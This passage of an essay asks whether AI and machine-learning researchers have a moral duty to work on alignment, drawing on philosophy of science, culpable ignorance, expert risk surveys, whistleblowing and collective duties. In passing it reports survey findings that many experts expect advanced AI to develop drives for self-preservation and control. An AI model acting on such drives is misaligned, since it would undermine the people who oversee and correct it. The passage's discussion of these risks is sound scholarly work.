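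In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team needs to finish as fast as possible. If an organiser divides the pieces among the helpers and has them work separately, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. Giving each helper a complete set is only slightly better, because the team will barely outperform its best member. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that each can see what the others' latest pieces make possible. If one person directs all the others, the team can be no better than that person. Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate in the same way as the helpers who share a puzzle, by reading each other's results and taking whatever step they are best placed to take.

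He adds that nobody can aim basic research at practical benefits, because nobody can foresee them. On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell could not think of any technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, only months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

As evidence that planning fails, Polanyi describes an episode from the same year. The committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list important subjects that the universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped to draw up the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. When the Society circulated its recommendations a year later, the one that should have concerned him as a professor at Manchester never reached him. The episode is weak evidence, both because Polanyi had opposed the exercise from the start and because the Society was only offering advice, so its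 failure to change the universities shows little about what a planner with money and authority could do.

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is a better argument, but it supports something narrower than free choice of problem. The helpers have already agreed to work on one puzzle, and somebody recruited them because it was urgent. They choose only which piece to try next. This is a good reason to let alignment researchers follow their own hunches rather than a central plan, but it doesn't show that other researchers may decline to join them. Polanyi would answer that the puzzle is science as a whole, so a researcher helps to complete it wherever she works. That answer works if the aim is to advance knowledge in general, but people who worry about AI need one particular part of the puzzle completed by a deadline.

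Polanyi's scientists judge work by its plausibility, accuracy, systematic importance, intrinsic interest and originality. None of these criteria measures danger, so a problem that threatened everyone could score poorly on most of them. Polanyi excludes industrial and government laboratories, so his argument doesn't cover the AI companies. Like Bridgman, he allows for emergencies, in which he expects scientists to turn willingly to tasks of public interest.

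The Soviet record still counts against Bernal, because a government with the power to move scientists to the right problem can also move them to the wrong one or forbid work on the right one. Polanyi mentions that the Soviets stopped genetics research for twenty-five years, and Bernal publicly defended Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who led the campaign against it.

### The art of the soluble

Polanyi thought a scientist should choose a problem "neither too hard nor too easy for him", because one that is too hard wastes his abilities altogether. The immunologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". He thought good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve, since their job is to solve problems, not just work on them.

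Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Labs, said in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, that large consequences don't make a problem important unless somebody has a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems by that test, though anyone who solved one would have become extremely famous.

By Hamming's definition, alignment is unimportant to a researcher who has no idea how to begin. That would be absurd in the everyday sense of "unimportant", because a plague still matters when doctors run out of ideas. But Hamming was explaining how to do first-class research, and his definition is sensible for that purpose. A physicist who ignores it and spends thirty years on antigravity has probably ruined her career. She hasn't obviously wronged anyone, except perhaps whoever paid for the work.

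One can turn the advice into a moral claim. Skilled people are scarce, and every year the researcher spends getting nowhere on alignment is a year in which she could have helped patients. This seems right, but it's the kind of argument Singer makes, and it restricts her freedom instead of protecting it. If wasting her talent on an insoluble problem is wrong because of the good she could have done elsewhere, then wasting it on a soluble but trivial problem is wrong for the same reason. Turning the craft argument into a moral claim therefore doesn't help the free-choice view much, and if it remains career advice, it leaves the moral question open.

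Hamming thought a problem had to be important as well as soluble. He used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He also said that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop their other work when they see a way to attack one. The researcher could do this fairly easily by building scan software and keeping up with the alignment literature. But if everyone did the same, the field would suffer, because promising attacks rarely turn up unless somebody is looking for them.

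### Neglected diseases

The philosopher Philip Kitcher objects strongly to how medical research as a whole divides its effort, and his objection assumes that choices of problem are open to moral criticism. In 2001 he proposed a standard called well-ordered science, under which research should pursue the goals that well-informed people would endorse in a democratic discussion if they took each other's needs seriously. James Flory and Kitcher applied this standard to disease in 2004. In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) argue for reform using the resulting "fair-share" principle, which says that research money for diseases that are about equally tractable should be in proportion to the suffering each one causes. If a respiratory infection causes twice as much suffering as an equally tractable cancer, the infection should get about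 twice the funding.

The figures they report for 2001 are far from this. Those figures measure the burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life that people lose to a disease.

| Condition, 2001 | Burden (million DALYs) | Research funding ($ million) | Funding per DALY ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 1,470 | 105,900 | 72 |
| Diabetes | 16 | 1,653 | 102 |
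| Cardiovascular disease | 148 | 9,402 | 63 |
| Tuberculosis | 35 | 378 | 11 |
| Malaria | 46 | 288 | 6 |

Malaria caused nearly three times the burden of diabetes but received about a sixth as much research funding. If funding had been proportional to burden, malaria would have received about $3.3 billion. Reiss and Kitcher also quote an estimate that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis together made up 21 percent of the global burden and received 0.31 percent of research funds. The funding figure conflicts with the table, where malaria and tuberculosis alone receive 0.6 percent, but the gap between burden and funding is enormous with either figure.

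The cause is mostly commercial. Reiss and Kitcher use an estimate of $800 million for the cost of developing a new drug. Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, killed about 51,000 people in 2002. If all of them had bought a new drug, each would have had to pay over $15,000 to cover its development. But 88 percent of sufferers lived on less than $2 a day.

Funding for malaria research has grown since then. The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2023* put it at $603 million for 2022, about double the 2001 figure, not adjusted for inflation. The report estimated 608,000 malaria deaths that year, compared with the 1.27 million that Reiss and Kitcher cite for 2002. The two funding figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but even the 2022 figure is less than a fifth of malaria's proportional share in 2001.

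These numbers are a problem for Polanyi's argument, because drug companies set the agenda they describe according to expected sales, rather than scientists setting it by adjusting freely to each other's discoveries. De Winter (2012), in *How to Make the Research Agenda in the Health Sciences Less Distorted*, adds that rich countries spend their public research money mainly on their own diseases, and that funding favours medicines over things like diet, exercise and cleaner air, which are hard to sell. When governments leave research alone, scientists' curiosity doesn't necessarily decide its direction. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, reasonably suggests that we should take Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but moderate his conclusions.

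However, an unfair agenda doesn't mean that individual researchers are acting wrongly. The fair-share principle concerns how the world's research money is divided and doesn't determine who should change jobs. De Winter addresses his recommendations to governments, urging them to give more money to successful non-profit organisations such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. A cardiologist in 2001 was working on a disease that ruined many lives, and she would probably have achieved nothing if she had moved to malaria without a grant or a laboratory.

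The tractability condition also limits what the principle implies for alignment. Someone who thinks researchers have far better approaches to detecting cancer than to aligning AI can accept the principle and still deny that it calls for more alignment research.

### Rogaway and the cryptographers

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, criticized his fellow cryptographers in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), which he wrote in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Rogaway argues that cryptography rearranges power because it affects who can learn what about whom. Cryptographers who treat their subject as a collection of puzzles therefore influence politics whether they mean to or not.

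One of Rogaway's examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people use something like an email address as a public key. The mathematics is elegant, but a central authority generates everyone's private keys and could use them to read their messages. He thinks that academic cryptographers have put far too little effort into protecting ordinary people from mass surveillance, and that they should choose their problems with this in mind.

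The cardiologist could point to the lack of grants, but this excuse is weaker for a tenured cryptographer who can do much of her work with a computer and a whiteboard, and for the researcher, who has several job offers. Rogaway's argument applies most directly to the researcher's offer to work on AI capabilities, since more powerful AI systems would also change who has power over whom, even if she took the job only because the technical problems were interesting.

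Someone who rejects Rogaway's politics and believes that surveillance prevents terrorist attacks might urge cryptographers to help the intelligence agencies instead. But that person would also be criticising the choice of problem on moral grounds, so the disagreement does not support the idea that such choices are exempt from criticism.

### What moral pressure does to research

Even if the researcher's choice is open to criticism, pressing her to work on alignment may be a bad idea. Oppenheimer did not object in principle to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought it achieved very little. At worst, he wrote, it was a cover for careless and unscholarly intrusions into fields the scientists knew nothing about.

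Somebody who joins a field out of guilt, without an idea she believes in, may turn to work that sounds relevant because it is the easiest thing to produce before her contract ends. Her colleagues may hesitate to call it poor when her motives are so good. Employers may relabel their existing work as work on the problem. In a small field, a few hundred such recruits could also use up much of the supervision and reviewing that more promising newcomers need.

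It's hard to say how often any of this happens. Polanyi cites the psychologist Kurt Lewin's observation that people never become fully involved in a problem that is much too hard for them, which gives the worry some support. Bridgman's war work is some evidence against it. He seems to have felt that he ought to be doing more, and what he then did was useful to the bomb project. But he was using techniques he had spent decades developing. A sense of duty seems more likely to produce good research from somebody who already has the right skills than from somebody who has to learn them.

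The researcher's preference for medical images is some evidence of where she would do good work, and a reason for others not to push her too hard. It doesn't make every job equally acceptable, since she might find the capabilities work even more interesting.

Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, observes that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities expect scientists to benefit humanity and tie this responsibility to their freedom. She contrasts this with the prevailing view after the Second World War, which set freedom and responsibility against each other. The hospital job easily meets the expectation of benefiting humanity. In *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, Douglas also argues that both the minimum standards and the ideals should be more demanding for the scientific community than for individual scientists. If she is right, the researcher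 may be free to leave alignment to others, even though scientists as a whole must make sure someone works on it.

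## The case that knowledge, ability and past contribution create a stronger duty

If scientists as a whole must make sure that someone works on alignment, particular people have to do it. Defenders of special duties would look first to researchers who have a rare talent or a relevant job, who helped build the dangerous systems, or who know things about the danger that other people don't. Their view is narrower than Singer's, since it could leave most researchers free to choose their own problems.

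### Rare ability

In *Ethics of Scientific Research* (1994), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette gave an unusually strict account of what scientists owe the public. According to Janet Stemwedel's Scientific American article *What scientists ought to do for non-scientists, and why*, Shrader-Frechette argues that scientists have a monopoly on certain skills and equipment and the best chance of explaining scientific matters to the public, so if they ignore a pressing public need that only research can meet, nobody else will meet it.

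On this argument, the duty falls on the people who are hardest to replace, and its strength depends on what they would have to give up. James Harrison, an Australian whose blood contained a rare antibody, donated plasma more than 1,100 times, and the blood service used it to make a medicine that protects babies from a dangerous blood disease. If he had been the only possible donor, he would have had a duty to give an hour every few weeks, but not to spend his life in a hospital ward.

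The monopoly Shrader-Frechette describes belongs to scientists as a group, though. Thousands of people can run an electron microscope, so being able to run one gives no individual a special duty. An individual's ability must be rare even among scientists to create such a duty.

The argument fails when nobody knows which ability the problem requires. Harrison's doctors knew what his plasma would do. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture and then gave up professional mathematics, has a very rare talent, but nobody knows whether it would help with AI alignment, and it would be odd to accuse him of neglecting a duty to find out.

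Many people also find it unfair for a duty to grow with talent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin warned of "the slavery of the talented", in which the most gifted people have the least choice about how to live because everyone else has a claim on their abilities. This is a good objection to a duty to use one's talents as productively as possible, but it has little force against a duty to give up an hour.

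### Public training and professional role

Shrader-Frechette also holds that trained scientists have a duty to do research, because American taxpayers pay for much of their training, even at private universities, and expect useful knowledge in return. She adds that scientists who stop doing research gradually lose the skills the public paid for.

This argument covers almost everyone with an American doctorate in science, but it supports only a weak duty, because it leaves open what they should work on. The researcher choosing between job offers could repay the taxpayers at least as well by building hospital software as by working on alignment. She could arguably repay them in the capabilities job too, since that work also produces knowledge.

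Stemwedel offers herself as a hard case, because the public paid for her chemistry doctorate and she has produced no new chemical knowledge since the middle of 1994. She asks whether taxpayers could fairly try to recover their money. It seems they couldn't, because nobody mentioned a debt when she enrolled, and chemistry students sign no agreement to work in return for their training. Governments can set such terms. The US Military Academy at West Point charges no tuition but requires its graduates to serve at least five years on active duty.

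A professional role is a firmer basis for a duty. Someone whose job is to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour has agreed to look for it, and other people rely on her to do so. If she skips the tests or hides a bad result, she wrongs those people, much as a lifeguard wrongs swimmers by leaving the beach early. But this duty lasts only as long as the job and doesn't require anybody to take the job. The hospital would also give the researcher a role, with duties to its patients.

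### Having helped to create the danger

Many people who deny a general duty to help strangers still think you should clean up your own mess. If you drop a bottle on a beach and it breaks, you have to pick up the pieces, even if you have no duty to collect other people's glass. Past contribution to a problem can therefore support a stricter duty than ability or training can, and even Bridgman's followers could accept that duty.

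In AI, the argument from past contribution applies to the people who designed and trained the most capable systems. What each of them owes depends on how much she contributed, what she could have foreseen and how much she gained. If somebody else would have done the same work, she made less difference, but she still shares responsibility for what happened, just as a getaway driver does even if the gang had a second driver.

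The argument from past contribution fails for people who contributed innocently and indirectly. In 2012 a team from Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and the AI industry has relied on such chips ever since. The engineers who developed graphics chips in the 1990s had no reason to expect this. It seems implausible that one of them, now retired, owes the world several years of alignment research.

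A duty to repair also doesn't always require doing research. Someone who is good at making AI systems more powerful may be bad at making them safe, and might do more by advising a regulator or giving away some of her shares. The researcher has built nothing dangerous so far, so she has no duty of repair now, but she may acquire one if she takes the capabilities job.

### When ignorance excuses

The chip engineers have an excuse because they couldn't have known. People deserve blame for an act only if they were aware of certain things when they did it, a principle philosophers call the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John apparently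 has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what might happen as a result, and what his alternatives are. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse.

Being aware of something doesn't require knowing it for certain. The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes a man called Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar instead. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't know the powder was arsenic, but he is as guilty as any other poisoner. In the same way, an AI developer who released a system she believed to be dangerous couldn't defend herself by saying nobody knew for sure.

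Ignorance usually doesn't excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith uses the term "benighting" act for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that her later conduct is wrong. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known about the danger if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal.

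Michael Zimmerman argues that people are to blame for their ignorance much less often than we think. Suppose we blame John for not knowing how to use a treadmill because he threw away the manual. The epistemic condition applies to that act too, so he must have known that throwing the manual away was wrong. If he didn't, we have to keep looking further back until we find a moment at which he knowingly did wrong. *Ignorancia culpable* (González-Martín, 2022) discusses Zimmerman's example of Perry, who skips the part of a first-aid course that deals with accident victims, even though he believes he shouldn't because he won't know how to treat them. Most careless people, unlike Perry, never think about the matter, so on Zimmerman's view they are blameless.

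Critics reply that this would let people escape blame by not thinking. González-Martín holds that someone can be culpable because of beliefs she isn't conscious of at the time. He draws on William FitzPatrick, who thinks that ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person to avoid it and she failed to because of a vice such as laziness or indifference. González-Martín adds that engineers have extra duties to inform themselves, because they design technology that affects so many people. If he is right, engineers have fewer excuses for ignorance than other people do.

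Guerrero (2007) argues in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* that how much inquiry we can reasonably expect of someone depends on what they are about to do. Suppose Jack and Jill both want to know whether anybody is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the people who live in the town, so he may knock, shout and move on. Jill is going to demolish the house, so she has to check every room. Guerrero calls any fact that would make a planned act wrong a "blocker", and he thinks people generally have to check for the obvious ones. But if a man turned on a kitchen light and this gave two strangers in New York heart attacks by some completely obscure route, he would not be to blame for failing to check.

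For AI catastrophe, a programmer at the hospital is like Jack and a capabilities researcher is like Jill. The capabilities researcher also can't say that the risk is obscure, because in May 2023 many of the best-known people in her field signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Guerrero also thinks that honest inquiry is sometimes not enough. He imagines a man who wonders whether pigs have a moral status that makes it wrong to eat them. The man thinks hard, can't decide, and kills a pig for dinner although he has plenty of other food. Guerrero argues that the man isn't to blame for his ignorance, but is to blame for killing the pig when he knew he was unsure of its moral status, unless he believed that something of substantial moral importance compelled him to.

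An AI company is in a similar position if it tries and fails to find out whether a planned system would be safe, then builds it anyway. It might reply that the system would cure diseases, which is a much better reason than liking pork. Still, Guerrero's principle is about caution, and the researcher can obey it by taking the hospital job, so it doesn't give her a duty to work on alignment.

### How probable a risk must seem

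Guerrero mentions that his principle could apply whenever a person's confidence that an animal matters morally is between 0.35 and 0.65, though he prefers not to be so precise. That range would be far too high for a risk of extinction. Jill must not demolish a house if she thinks there is even a 10 percent chance that a family is inside.

The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the wartime atomic bomb project, apparently set a much lower limit. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of the explosion destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. A 10 percent risk is over 30,000 times as high. The comparison is rough, because Compton's colleagues could use well-tested physics to rule the disaster out, and nobody can do that for AI. But it shows that even a very small probability can matter when the possible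 harm is so great.

The threshold also depends on what the duty would require. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in 1,000 has ample reason to spend a weekend reading about it, but it would take much more to show that she must change careers.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said too little was known to give an estimate.

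A newcomer can't settle how large the risk is by picking the experts she prefers. Suppose she thinks the sceptics, who put the risk at zero, are four times as likely to be right as those who put it at 50 percent. Her own estimate should then be 10 percent. For it to fall below 1 percent, she would have to be more than 98 percent sure that the sceptics are right.

A sceptic can fairly object that anyone could raise such an average by naming a high number. Giving more weight to people with better arguments would address this, but that is hard to do when nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Having no idea how large the risk is doesn't justify ignoring it, just as having no idea whether the house was occupied wouldn't justify Jill in demolishing it.

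### What AI researchers believe and know

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

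The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Seventy-two percent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

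Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can't later claim not to have known about it. But the 90 percent of recipients who didn't reply may think differently, and the survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several public estimates from people who have worked at these companies, including over 10 percent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

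Researchers may also hold such views without thinking about them much. Portfolio mentions another study, in which only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

Other recent polls also found widespread concern, though they asked about different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach than extinction. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers, governments and other governing bodies.

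In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about whether self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found this very plausible and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible.

Researchers can know that their colleagues are worried without knowing why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each listed idea or had only heard its name.

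| Idea | Meaning | Unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue what people intend | 33 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58 |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63 |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2 |
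| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data | 43 |

So a third of these experts could truthfully say that they barely knew the alignment problem. That may not excuse them, since 77 percent of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who agrees with that but has never looked into the subject is like Smith's doctor, who presumably knew that he ought to read his journals.

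Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 percent thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (0.23, or about 5 percent of the variation). The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

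People can know an idea without knowing the technical term for it. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 percent expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. When Field had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general, their opinions hardly changed. Many sceptics might be wrong, but they have probably heard the main arguments and rejected them rather than avoided the question.

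### Whether awareness creates a duty

Suppose a sceptic changes her mind. Has she acquired a new duty, or only lost an excuse for neglecting an old one?

For harmful acts, it makes sense to say that knowledge removes an excuse. If Jill demolishes an occupied house, she acts wrongly whether or not she knows it is occupied, and her knowledge affects only how much we blame her. If building a certain AI system is wrong because it endangers everyone, it was wrong before its builders understood the danger.

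A duty to help can depend on what a person knows. Someone who walks past a pond without seeing the child drowning in it has done nothing wrong, and it would be odd to say he needs an excuse. He has a duty to wade in only once he notices the child or has reason to look. Likewise, learning about the risk from AI can give a capable researcher a duty to help that she didn't have before.

If learning about a danger brings new duties, people have a motive not to learn. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang observed this in an experiment reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants could take $6 for themselves and give a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants could see their own payoffs but had to click a button to find out what the stranger would get. Although clicking was free, 44 percent didn't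 do it.

Avoiding knowledge in this way doesn't free anyone from blame. A researcher who won't read about alignment because she fears it would oblige her to change jobs already suspects the arguments are good. Even Zimmerman could blame her, because she is like Perry, who knew what he was doing when he skipped the first-aid session.

She also has less reason to fear learning about dangers than she may think, because in most cases what she learns should affect where she puts her effort more than how much effort she owes. She has only one working life, and any limit on how much she must sacrifice would apply however many dangers she knew about.

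### The duty to warn

Learning of a danger may give someone a duty to find out more, to warn others or to work on the problem. Finding out more usually takes the least effort, and this duty is strictest for people who, like Jill, are about to do something dangerous. The duty to warn falls mainly on people who know something others don't.

In June 1945, seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a report on the atomic bomb. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. It is hard to think of people with a clearer duty to speak, because they had helped to build the bomb and secrecy prevented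 almost everybody else from raising the alarm.

Franck and his colleagues didn't persuade the government. Within days, a panel of scientific advisers that included Oppenheimer reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They had kept their warning within official channels, and the public couldn't read it until the following year. Whether Franck and his colleagues should have gone further depends on how much a wartime promise of secrecy should count, but they had fulfilled at least the part of their duty that was compatible with that promise.

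In July 1955, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It was signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, most of them physicists. Everybody already knew that the bomb existed, and the signatories revealed no secrets, but they had the authority to tell the public that the danger was real. They wrote that, among the experts, "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

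Bridgman was one of the eleven signatories. Signing was consistent with his earlier view, because a scientist can choose to warn people without accepting that society has a right to demand the warning.

Today's AI researchers can find themselves in either situation. The researcher with the job offers has only read arguments that anyone can find online, and after so many public warnings, one more from her would add little. An employee of an AI company is more like Franck if she has seen an alarming test result that nobody outside the company knows about. She may also risk her job, her shares and perhaps her visa by speaking out.

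In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to promise not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

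California has since met part of this demand. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. These employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

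The law protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not qualify. It covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not conversations with journalists. For employees it does protect, fear of losing their job is a weaker excuse for staying silent.

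A warning can also be wrong, and frequent false alarms would make people ignore the true ones. Anyone who warns others should therefore state her confidence, her evidence and any interest of her own. In a series of filmed interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released in 2026, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

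### From awareness to work

Awareness alone is the weakest ground for a duty to work on the problem. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also appears in the Palisade interviews, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that he would leave the company if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Others with similar fears have resigned. Nanda's reason for staying depends on both how large he thinks the danger is and what he can do about it.

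A librarian who agreed with Nanda's estimate would have good reason to read more about AI and perhaps write to her representative, but hardly a duty to retrain as an alignment researcher. The researcher with the job offers already knows machine learning, so the same estimate would give her a much stronger reason to find out whether she is good at alignment research before taking the hospital job.

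## The case that the duty belongs to groups

Some philosophers conclude that the duty to solve alignment belongs to companies, funders and governments, or to a profession, or to humanity as a whole, and that an individual owes at most her part in what they do. Nobody expects a single researcher to solve the problem, whereas an AI company could move two hundred engineers onto it next month, a research funder could pay for a thousand doctorates, and a government could demand safety tests before a system goes on sale. This view would explain how there could be a duty to solve alignment that no individual researcher has. But its defenders have to explain how a group can owe anything, particularly a group with no leader or plan.

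### Strangers who could act together

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagined bystanders who watch one man beat another to death. Two or more of them could almost certainly have subdued the attacker without serious injury. Held thought we would blame the bystanders, as a random collection of people, for failing to act as a group.

Held is more cautious about cases in which nobody can easily tell what to do. If passers-by could free a man from a collapsed building but he dies while they argue about how, she thinks they may be to blame for not organising themselves into a group that could have chosen a method, but not for failing to find the right one. Schmid similarly holds that strangers can deserve collective blame if they had practical knowledge of what they should have been doing together. Machine-learning researchers are more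 like the people at the collapsed building, because nobody knows which approach to alignment will work.

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that each member of an unorganised crowd may have a "collectivisation duty" to take steps towards forming a group that can make decisions. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to act. Collins assumes that only agents can have duties to act, and that "ought" implies "can". Before the group forms, then, nobody seems to have a duty to do what only an organised group could do, because the crowd isn't an agent and none of its members can do it.

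In one of Collins's later examples, a swimmer is drowning and five strangers on the beach can reach him only by motorboat. It takes all five to launch the boat and pull him in, and only Laura knows anything about rescues, so she tells each of the others what to do. Researchers worried about AI could similarly have a duty to set up an institute or a shared research programme, even if few of them had a duty to spend their careers there. But no one in alignment knows, as Laura does, what each person should do. The members of a new institute could decide what to try first, but they wouldn't know how to solve the problem.

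Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks people can sometimes have a duty together without forming a new organisation. In 2011, eight passers-by lifted a burning car off a motorcyclist after several attempts with too few people. They had no decision procedure, but together they did what none could have done alone. In *Joint Moral Duties* (2014), Schwenkenbecher argues that people in this position have a joint duty to save the man, and that each therefore has an individual duty to help lift. If each had only a duty to cooperate, we could accuse someone who walked off of not helping to move a car, but not of failing to save a life. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), she corrects Held by arguing that a random collection can't fail in a duty, because it isn't an agent. When bystanders don't act, they fail as individuals to do something they should have done together.

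Joint duties of this kind are rare. Schwenkenbecher thinks they exist only when acting together is fairly easy, everyone can see what to do and has a good chance of succeeding, and nobody has to make a disproportionate sacrifice. AI researchers scattered across the world don't meet those conditions for solving alignment. On her account, they should still either help create the conditions for a joint duty or do whatever else would help.

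Bill Wringe argues in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that even humanity as a whole can have an obligation, although it isn't an agent, because the people we address when we state an obligation needn't be the ones who have it. When we say that small children mustn't make a noise in a theatre, we are addressing their parents, who must keep them quiet. Wringe's political example is Germany in 1945, where one might hold that the German people had a responsibility to put members of the Nazi regime on trial. No individual could do that, and no German state existed that could, but individuals could help to build a state with proper courts.

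Schwenkenbecher replies that the people of the world can't jointly hold a duty because they have so little ability to act together. Wringe thinks the principle that "ought" implies "can" requires at most that a group be able to become an agent, and nobody has shown that humanity couldn't organise itself.

The disagreement has little effect on what the researcher choosing between job offers should do, since both philosophers would say she should help organise a response if she can. It has more effect on who else has a duty. If Wringe is right, a dairy farmer might share an obligation to prevent an AI catastrophe, though perhaps all he could do is vote for a government that takes the danger seriously.

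### Research groups as the bearers of responsibility

Unlike strangers on a beach, scientists mostly work in organised groups already. Politi argues in *The collective responsibilities of science* that science's responsibilities belong primarily to these groups, not to individual scientists. Scientists have to produce reliable knowledge and also direct their research towards what society needs, and an individual may not know which to put first. A research team can divide these tasks among its members.

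Politi builds on two earlier theories. Will Fleisher and Dunja Šešelja think that when a field is about to make a collective mistake, such as dropping a good hypothesis too early, scientists must mobilise their colleagues, who must then join in. Politi asks who should start, the postdoctoral fellow with an article due at the end of the month or the world-famous professor. Kristina Rolin would give such duties to people with special roles. If someone is drowning off a crowded beach, the lifeguard should go in, because a mass rescue by amateurs could put more people in danger. But Politi worries that this leaves everybody else with too little responsibility.

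His solution is to combine special roles with what Collins calls membership duties. These can be as small as checking that the person responsible for a task is doing it, and stepping in only if she isn't. In an AI laboratory of twenty people, three might work on safety while the other seventeen make sure that the three have enough computing time and that managers read their reports. If managers ignored the reports, the seventeen couldn't excuse themselves by saying safety was somebody else's job.

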